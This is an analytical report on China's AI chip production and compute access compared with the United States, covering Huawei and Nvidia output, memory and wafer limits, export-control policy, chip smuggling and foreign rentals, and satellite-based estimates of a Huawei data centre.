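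Comparing China with the United States, rather than Huawei with Nvidia, makes little difference. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's AI compute production to Huawei, and Nvidia is likewise not the only American designer, with roughly two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use. If both shares hold for 2026, China produces about 3% as much computing power as American designers do.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reached a similar result by a simpler method in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025). He multiplied the performance figures in Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans by assumed production. If Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which he considered very aggressive assumptions, their combined performance would be 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second.

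The weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate is the amount of smuggled memory, which Epoch inferred from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls highly speculative. But even without any smuggling, Huawei would still have most of the memory in the table.

The estimate also shows that Huawei is working around its shortage of HBM by using slower memory in half of its chips. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would be unable to make even one million chips in 2026. They were about right that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, but they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but puts less strain on memory. It reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing the answer.

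### Why memory is the first limit and performance the second

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also estimated Huawei's production using only HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC. In that case, Huawei would produce around one million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

This is a low baseline because it leaves out chips with slower memory. The 750,000 Ascend 950PRs alone equal over 1.5% of Nvidia's 2026 output. Huawei may make more chips of this kind. AsiaOne reported that in September Huawei announced two versions of the next generation, the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third. The names follow those of the 950, so the 960PR may also lack HBM.

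The total computing power Huawei can produce with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips depends on how much usable memory it has and how much computing power it can pair with each gigabyte. Epoch AI uses these two factors to break down Nvidia's advantage over Huawei if Huawei relies on Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
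| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |

In 2026, Huawei produces less computing power than Nvidia mostly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By 2028, the Chinese memory maker CXMT should be making far more HBM, but extra memory will help Huawei less because Nvidia will have moved to much more powerful chips that support far more computing per gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

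Huawei compares better with Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Measured by bandwidth, chips with Chinese HBM would amount to 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth is often the better guide to how fast a chip can generate answers, so Huawei's disadvantage in inference may be smaller than its disadvantage in H100e.

Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 quadrillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, almost seven times as many as the Ascend 950, which does 2 quadrillion. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead over the 950 to grow to 17.5 times in 2027, when Rubin replaces the B300. Huawei has since brought the 960DT forward by nine months. If it is twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei originally planned for the 960, Rubin will be about nine times as fast as the 960DT.

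*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that, even with the faster schedule, Huawei will probably stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030, both in chip performance and in the computing power it produces. Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, partly by designing its chips for less precise numbers, which take less silicon to process. Nvidia can do the same, and its transistors are already denser.

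### What could raise China's output sooner

SMIC's capacity is the most immediate reason for optimism about Chinese production. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the illustrative yield of 30%, making all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI estimated for 2026 would take about 40,000 wafers, less than 6% of a year's production at 60,000 a month. If SMIC made only Ascend dies, it could produce tens of millions a year.

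Other estimates of SMIC's starting point are lower. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, puts China's output of such wafers at under 20,000, presumably a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Some of Nikkei's sources said Beijing wants another 500,000 by 2030. Even 20,000 a month would be enough for today's Ascend chips. Wafer supply will matter more once memory is plentiful, or if Huawei decides to build chips with more computing power per gigabyte of memory, which takes more silicon.

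AI chip production depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese memory maker CXMT to raise the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. That would be 12% of the world's HBM wafers, but a smaller share of its HBM, because CXMT's overall yield is only around 25%. About 35% of its memory dies work, and about 70% of those survive stacking and packaging. CXMT is still struggling with stacks of eight dies, while its competitors sell stacks of twelve.

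CXMT also has a commercial reason to hold back on HBM. Ordinary memory is in short supply worldwide and currently earns higher margins than HBM, and a wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits. The company's prospectus for a stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push CXMT to make more HBM anyway. According to Tom's Hardware, Citrini Research says that officials are also pressing CXMT to share its technology with three other Chinese manufacturers.

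Epoch AI considered a case very favourable to China, in which the country's HBM wafer capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then produce chips equivalent to roughly 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030, up to 20 times its 2026 output. That would transform what Chinese companies can do, but it would be only 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

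A Chinese EUV machine would remove the limit on transistor density. Reuters found that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, which generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. It lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the team struggled to get precision optics like those Germany's Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. As of August 2026, the prototype had still not made a working chip, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

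In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Commercial machines need hundreds of watts, because a weak source takes too long to expose each wafer. Li expected mass production of the light source between 2029 and 2031, and a complete machine needs much more than a light source. China could well take less time than the 18 years ASML took to get from prototype to commercial chips, since it has former ASML staff, second-hand parts and proof that the method works. But even if China made its first working chip in 2030, volume production would still come in the decade after that.

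Huawei can also link more chips together. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips, each of which can communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei already sells a system of 384 chips and plans to ship one of 8,192, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the end of 2026. The Atlas 950 has about 17 times the peak speed of Nvidia's system but uses 114 times as many chips. It also can't connect them all at full speed, because data between distant chips has to pass through several shared links. The software therefore has to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips.

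Mixture-of-experts models may suit this design, since engineers can spread the experts over many weak chips. Confirming this would require data on the speed of Huawei's connections under full load and results from real work, which Huawei has not published. In September 2026, TechNode reported Huawei's claim that customers had more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C, so such results should exist. Linking chips can make better use of Huawei's supply, but it doesn't increase that supply. All the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would fill only about 130 SuperPoDs.

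For the years after 2030, Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors into the same area without printing smaller features. The company began with phone chips in 2026 and reports a 54% increase in density. It plans to first use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030 and aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm-class process by 2031.

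Phone chips are much easier to stack. Epoch AI takes a phone die of 137 mm² and assumes a yield of 70%, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² die yields only 12%. If a factory bonds two whole wafers together, both dies in a stack have to work:

$$0.70^2 = 49\% \qquad\qquad 0.12^2 \approx 1.4\%$$

The factory can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies and bonding only good ones, but it must then place each die individually with extreme precision. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip. China has experienced packaging companies, and export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines it needs. The controls do cover some of the tools for making the vertical connections, which become more important as the number of layers grows.

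LogicFolding would still have to beat competing chips that are also improving. Nvidia reportedly plans to use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process and stack processor dies in 2028, two years before Huawei's first stacked Ascend.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics of export controls argue that they push China to build what it would otherwise have bought. Huawei's account supports this. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, a report on the company's annual conference, rotating chairman Eric Xu said that controls had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei has also set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier.

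Because of export controls, Chinese suppliers have customers while their products are still poor. Wang and colleagues believe that Chinese chip designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it. Because they mostly can't, CXMT can sell memory despite a 25% yield and improve by making more of it. The same is true of lithography. In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines for SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) points out that only a month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s.

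The forecast may still be right about scale. James puts the Chinese target at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) likewise describes the step as a move towards limited commercial use.

Supporters of controls reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. Hefei began funding CXMT in 2016, two years before the United States started pressing the Dutch over EUV. Beijing also blocked imports of Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025, which McGuire thinks was probably a negotiating tactic. If Beijing is willing to reserve customers for Huawei, lifting American controls would not necessarily take those customers away.

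Supporters can also point to evidence that the controls have held China back. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM for all the processor dies that Chinese factories could make, Huawei could have produced over five million 910Cs in 2026. Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls in trade talks, which suggests it did not think they were helping China. People involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years.

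Much of the disagreement comes from treating all controls alike. A ban on finished AI chips gives Huawei more customers and takes nothing away from its factories, so it probably speeds up substitution. A ban on tools or memory also creates customers for Chinese suppliers, but it deprives Huawei and SMIC of inputs they now need to make chips. CXMT grew by stockpiling foreign equipment, and it might be further behind if the controls on it had been stricter.

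China's losses and gains from the controls also come at different times. It loses chips immediately, but a domestic industry for the most difficult tools will not make up for them until the 2030s. So far the losses are much larger, since Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia after four years of broad controls. The controls will have held China back when it mattered if the most important uses of AI come within this decade. But if competition continues for decades, the United States may have traded a temporary lead for a Chinese chip industry it cannot influence. Nobody can measure the net effect, because we cannot observe how China would have developed without the controls.

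Other excluded states could benefit from China's effort to replace foreign chips without funding it, but only if China has chips to sell them. For now it has none to spare. Huawei admitted in September that its supply can't keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

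## How finished chips reach countries that cannot make them

A state that can't make enough AI chips can buy them, smuggle them, have them made in another company's name, or rent time on them abroad. Chinese companies have used all four routes since 2022. These routes have added a great deal to China's compute, but the country still has only a small share of the world's total.

### Who holds the chips

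Published shares of the world's AI compute seem to conflict because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It also attributes 71% to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of Chinese companies at just over 5%.

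| Share | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| United States 72%, China about 10% | Where chips have ended up since 2022, from customs and production records | Who owns or rents them |
| Five American companies 71% | Chips these companies owned at the end of 2025, in any country | Other American owners, and where the chips are |
| Chinese companies just over 5% | Chips that companies based in China had bought by the end of 2025, including Huawei's | Smuggled chips and compute rented abroad |

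The 72% and 71% figures are close by coincidence. The five companies keep some of their chips in other countries, and the United States also contains chips that belong to other owners. One of those owners, Elon Musk's xAI, had about 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so American companies together owned at least 74%.

Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between the 5% and 10% estimates of China's share. The lower estimate gives Chinese companies about 1.2 million of the world's roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is another 660,000, which would bring China's share to over 8%. A count based on customs records may include some of these chips, because Chinese importers have little reason to hide them from their own government. The rest of the difference could come from the dates, since the 10% figure is from October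 2026.

Neither way of counting shows who uses the chips. As Epoch AI points out, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train and run their models on. If a Chinese company rents a cluster in Malaysia, the chips count towards Malaysia's share by location and the owner's share by ownership. China's usable compute is therefore larger than either share implies, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much it rents.

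### Licensed sales

The simplest way to get restricted chips is to buy them before the restrictions begin. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022. The United States introduced its broad chip controls in October 2022, but High-Flyer could keep the chips it already had.

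Nvidia then designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s, before the US government began requiring a licence for the chip in April 2025. It lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20.

The current policy on more powerful chips dates from January 2026. Until then, the US government presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell a chip like the H200 to China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. One is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The other is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000, where

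$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

The H200 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B300 does 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 54,000. The United States still doesn't allow the B300's sale to China.

A seller must also show that the exports won't make American customers wait longer for chips. Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. This cap will become more restrictive for the H200 as American buyers move on to newer chips and stop adding to its US sales. The buyer in China has to screen its own remote customers, and the seller has to list any from China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

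Every shipment must pass through an American laboratory for testing. This lets the US government charge a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, only the H200 and AMD's MI325X are subject to both the new policy and the tariff.

By May 2026 the United States had approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company may reportedly buy up to 100,000 of the chips, but most of them must stay outside mainland China.

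Beijing is now the main obstacle to H200 sales. About 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong because China hasn't approved large-scale imports, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). An H200 counts as one H100e, so this stock is almost as large as all the compute that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China through 2025, and about two-thirds of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

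China has let in only small batches of H200s. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and by November several large internet companies had received about that number. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. This reserves most of the market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors while easing the shortage in training, where Chinese chips perform worst.

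Chinese companies would buy far more chips if they could. At the end of October, a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips cost over 6 million yuan on mainland China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that US rules still allow, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

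Most of these orders will go unfilled. Chinese customers together have ordered over six million cards, but Nvidia can reportedly make at most three million worldwide in 2027. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10% of what they asked for. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) puts deliveries by early 2027 at about 1%. Even where both governments permit a sale, Chinese buyers may have to wait for Nvidia to make the cards.

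### Smuggling

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a country where the sale is legal and then send them on to China. Selling them inside China isn't a crime, so dealers there can advertise openly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses evidence from both ends of this trade to estimate how much compute reached China.

Epoch AI collected allegations about chip exports from indictments and news investigations, covering about 157,000 chips with computing power equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centres and found about 86,000 chips, leaving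 about 50,000 unaccounted for.

Some of the allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, much smuggling never comes to light. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$S = \frac{A\,r}{d}$$

where $A$ is the compute in the allegations, $r$ is the share of it that really reached China and $d$ is the share of all smuggling that becomes public. Epoch AI's median for $d$ is 25%, and its median result from this method is 530,000 H100e, so $r$ must be a little under a half. If only 10% of smuggling becomes public, the same calculation gives 1.3 million H100e. If 80% does, it gives about 170,000. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

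At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by how many chips each one sells. It assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year for most of the period. Adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000 H100e, about a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

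Other researchers have produced similar figures, but these provide less confirmation than independent estimates would. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI also took much of its dealer model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

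Trade records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100e. Two countries' records can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and not every server contains AI chips. The same machines may also appear in the criminal cases, so adding the 180,000 to the estimate could count them twice.

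C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also found diverted chips in trade data. It examined six months of government records and counted only the chips explicitly mentioned in them, so it believes its total is almost certainly too low.

Smuggling seems to grow when legal supply shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from about 160,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. While the United States restricted the H20, dealers sold over $1 billion worth of banned chips, according to the Financial Times. The recent arrests may have slowed the trade, but H200 prices have tripled, which makes each successful shipment more profitable.

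Smuggled chips are also less useful than chips bought legally. Dealers described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, enough to run models for customers but far too few to train a frontier model. A buyer who wants a large cluster has to combine many such orders or find a smuggler who works on the scale alleged in the Supermicro case.

### Chips made for a proxy

Huawei got around the controls earlier in the supply chain by having another company order its processors. American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, but in October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

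TSMC made roughly three million dies for Huawei in this way. That number is an estimate, but even an approximate figure shows how much a single deception can achieve. The Ascend 910C uses two dies and equals about 0.8 of an H100, so three million dies could supply 1.5 million chips, or

$$1.5\text{ million} \times 0.8 \approx 1.2\text{ million H100e}$$

This is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Huawei got less than this, because some dies fail during packaging and each finished chip also needs scarce high-bandwidth memory. But it bought the dies at ordinary factory prices, without paying smugglers or illegally moving finished AI chips across a border.

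A contract manufacturer can't always tell from a chip's design who will use it. Since January 2025, American rules have therefore required manufacturers to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule removes some ways of overcoming that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. The Bureau of Industry and Security says this gives the government oversight of companies that try to use advanced factories in third countries.

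Huawei would find it hard to get dies from TSMC this way again on the same scale, because TSMC now has to check new customers carefully and an order for millions of large dies stands out. But the dies Huawei already has help explain why it could still make the 910C in 2026.

### Renting chips abroad

A company can rent compute in another country instead of importing chips. It sends its data and programs to a data centre there, trains or runs a model and copies the results home. Fortune (2025) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to take the finished models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was looking into the report.

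Renting chips in a data center abroad is the easiest way to get access to them. The data center's owner has already bought the chips, connected them to the electricity supply and got them working together. A customer can pay for a few months and avoid the cost of a building it may not need later. Customs officers have nothing to inspect except perhaps a hard drive, and a customer that wants to hide its identity can have a shell company sign the contract.

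Rented access is also the easiest kind to take away. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, while a smuggled chip keeps working for years after the smuggler is arrested. The customer keeps any model weights it has copied to its own computers, but if it was also using the rented chips to serve the public, that service stops until it finds other chips.

The United States used this weakness in its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster puts the licensing threshold at a TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

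A customer can still do a lot with 760 chips. If it ran them as efficiently as Meta ran its Llama 3 cluster, it could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about

$$\frac{3.3\times10^{24}}{760 \times 10^{15} \times 0.36} \approx 1.2\times10^{7}\text{ seconds}$$

or 140 days. Today's frontier models take far more compute, so the rule leaves room for small projects and for repeating work from 2024. A company could also rent smaller amounts in several unconnected data centres. That is awkward for training, which needs the chips to exchange data constantly, but it works well for inference.

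Data centres that already supplied more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may be unable to buy American chips. The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips. Chinese companies may therefore lose much of their rented compute early in 2027, unless the government grants many licences.

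Lawyers disagree with the government about which chip rentals were legal before the November rule. In April 2026 Epoch AI described renting chips abroad as generally permitted, apart from some prohibited uses and customers. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about earlier arrangements "contestable". If the government's view prevails, companies that rented out chips could face penalties for contracts they believed were lawful.

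Enforcement depends on data centre operators knowing who their customers are. An operator in Malaysia may not know who is behind a customer registered in Singapore, and it loses money if it asks too many questions. The US government has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which suggests that it doesn't expect operators to enforce the rules themselves.

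### Countries other than China

Russia and Iran face the same American restrictions as China but have far weaker chip industries. They can't benefit from the January policy on the H200, which covers only China and Macau. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a smuggling trade that brings American technology to both Russia and China. There is no good public estimate of how many AI chips either Russia or Iran has.

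Smuggled chips are probably expensive for Russia and Iran. A smuggler can sell a server full of H200s in China for three times last year's price, so a buyer in Moscow or Tehran has to offer at least as much. But a smaller country may not need many chips. It could run a large open-weight model for government use on a few dozen, and a shipment that small is much harder to detect than the ones in the Supermicro case.

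Huawei would be the natural supplier for countries under American restrictions, but in 2026 it shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make. The unfilled orders for Nvidia's workstation cards suggest that this won't change soon.

Beijing could still decide to send some Huawei chips abroad for political reasons. One percent of Huawei's expected 2026 output would be about 8,800 H100e. Losing that much would barely affect Chinese companies, but for Iran it might be more compute than smugglers could deliver in a year. Russia and Iran can't count on Huawei as a commercial supplier, though either might receive chips as a favour and would then depend on China for spare parts and software.

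The Gulf states are in a different position because they have money and good relations with Washington. They can buy the best chips, but only with a licence. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the two approvals come to roughly 175,000 H100e, which was less than 1% of the world's stock at the time but is enough to build large clusters. War could also disrupt the region's plans. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

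Countries outside the United States and China share the remaining 18% of compute, and rich ones such as Japan and Germany can afford far more of it than most. For a company in Kenya or Bolivia, renting from an American cloud company is often the only practical way to use a large number of chips. The US government could end that access with a new rule. Brazil and Indonesia recently lost easy access to chips because of what other people might do with the ones they import.

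### How much leakage changes the distribution

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling gave China more than half as much compute as the 1.2 million H100e that Chinese companies had bought legally or made at home by the end of 2025. At the upper end of its range, smuggling supplied more than legal purchases and domestic production combined.

Smuggled chips make much less difference to the balance between China and the United States. Without them, the five largest American owners had about 13 times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined. Including the median estimate of smuggled compute, the American owners had about eight times as much, and even 1.6 million smuggled H100e would leave them with between five and six times as much. Counting American companies outside the top five would widen the gap.

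Smugglers also have to deliver more computing power each year to keep their share, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The 660,000 H100e that smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025 equals about ten days of Nvidia's expected production in 2026, and the stock in Hong Kong equals slightly less. If Beijing released all the chips in Hong Kong now, China's share of the world's compute would rise by only one or two percentage points.

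Rented compute could change these ratios faster than smuggling, because a cloud provider can supply tens of thousands of chips under one contract. The amount rented is unknown, which is the largest gap in the estimates for 2025. From February 2027, much of this renting will depend on American licences, and Chinese companies that have been training models abroad will need to find chips at home for that work.

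## Large clusters and electricity

To train a frontier model, a developer needs many chips working on the same job at the same time. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and has another 400,000 coming, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run of that size. A country with the same number of chips spread across 500 separate server rooms would have as much total compute, but it would struggle to train the same model.

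### What the chips exchange

At each step of training, the cluster processes a batch of data and calculates the gradient, a list of how much each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. It then changes the weights and starts on the next batch. The simplest way to divide the work is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Each group calculates its own gradient, and the groups average their gradients so that every copy stays the same.

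A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split each copy of it across several. Some chips hold the early layers and others the later ones, or several chips share a single matrix multiplication. These chips have to exchange intermediate results many times within one training step. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in training clusters, describes exchanges of gigabytes within hundreds of milliseconds.

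An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for decentralized training of a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, as an example. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, exchanging one full gradient would take about eight days. The whole training run needed roughly 235,000 such exchanges, which would take 5,000 years.

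If the chips compute for a time $T_c$ and then wait for an exchange that takes $T_x$, they are busy for a share

$$u = \frac{T_c}{T_c + T_x}$$

of the time. An experiment in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) fits this formula closely. The researchers trained a small model of 1.5 billion weights on eight linked machines that exchanged data only once every 100 steps. With links of 100 megabits a second, the chips were busy 36% of the time, so they waited about 1.8 times as long as they worked. Links twice as fast should halve the wait and raise the busy share to 53%, which is what the researchers found.

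Inside a data centre, the links are thousands of times faster, and engineers can hide much of the remaining delay by sending one set of results while the chips calculate the next. Even so, Meta had to write new communication software for clusters of more than 100,000 chips because the usual methods became too slow (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*).

### How size multiplies failures

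Every group waits for the others, so one slow or broken machine can hold up the whole exchange. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (2026) predicts that this problem will grow with the size of the cluster. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 cluster, a cluster of 150,000 chips would stop about every 20 minutes.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers simulated the effect of chip failures on training. They assumed each chip fails once a year, a much higher rate than Meta's, so a cluster of 150,000 chips would have a failure every three and a half minutes. The table shows how much of the cluster's time goes to useful work.

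| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group that stops at each failure | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group that can continue with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 16 groups that don't wait for one another | 99% | 96% | 86% |

With the simplest arrangement, a cluster 16 times as large does only four times as much useful work. In another arrangement, a central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and leaves out the rest until they recover. A Google team reports that models trained this way perform about as well as those trained normally. The team tested the method on thousands of real chips but only simulated its use on millions.

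### Estimating a Chinese data centre from its roof

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how many chips it contains, mainly from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how many it can run. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of cooling units at each building, estimated how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could use.

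The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone's buildings have few cooling towers and probably don't contain powerful AI chips, since AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. That leaves four buildings in the other two zones, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts (MW).

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were operating. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite takes the picture. They concluded that three of the four buildings were running and that the fourth would start by December.

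Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, also allows for empty racks. The reported occupancy for the area is about 76%, so the four buildings would use

$$286 \times 0.76 \approx 217\text{ MW}$$

The three already running account for 170 MW. Cottier and Bye worked out which chips they contain by assuming that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them. They estimate about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The 910Cs would be about 11% of those Huawei had sold by the end of March, which Cottier and Bye consider plausible.

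SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 1,112,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger therefore has

$$\frac{81{,}000}{1{,}112{,}000} \approx 7\%$$

as much computing power, or between 3% and 13% if only the uncertainty about Horinger counts. The Colossus 2 figure is firmer, because SpaceX disclosed chip numbers when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Neither figure necessarily describes a single cluster, since Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre whether or not a network joins them. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips come to about 250,000 H100e, three times as many as all of Horinger.

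Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e and 351 MW in early 2028, when another building opens with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. It expects Colossus 2 to have 1,824,000 H100e a year earlier. Even if Colossus 2 then stopped growing, Horinger would have less than 8% as much compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the largest will have around eight million H100e in February 2028, and Horinger will have less than 2% of that.

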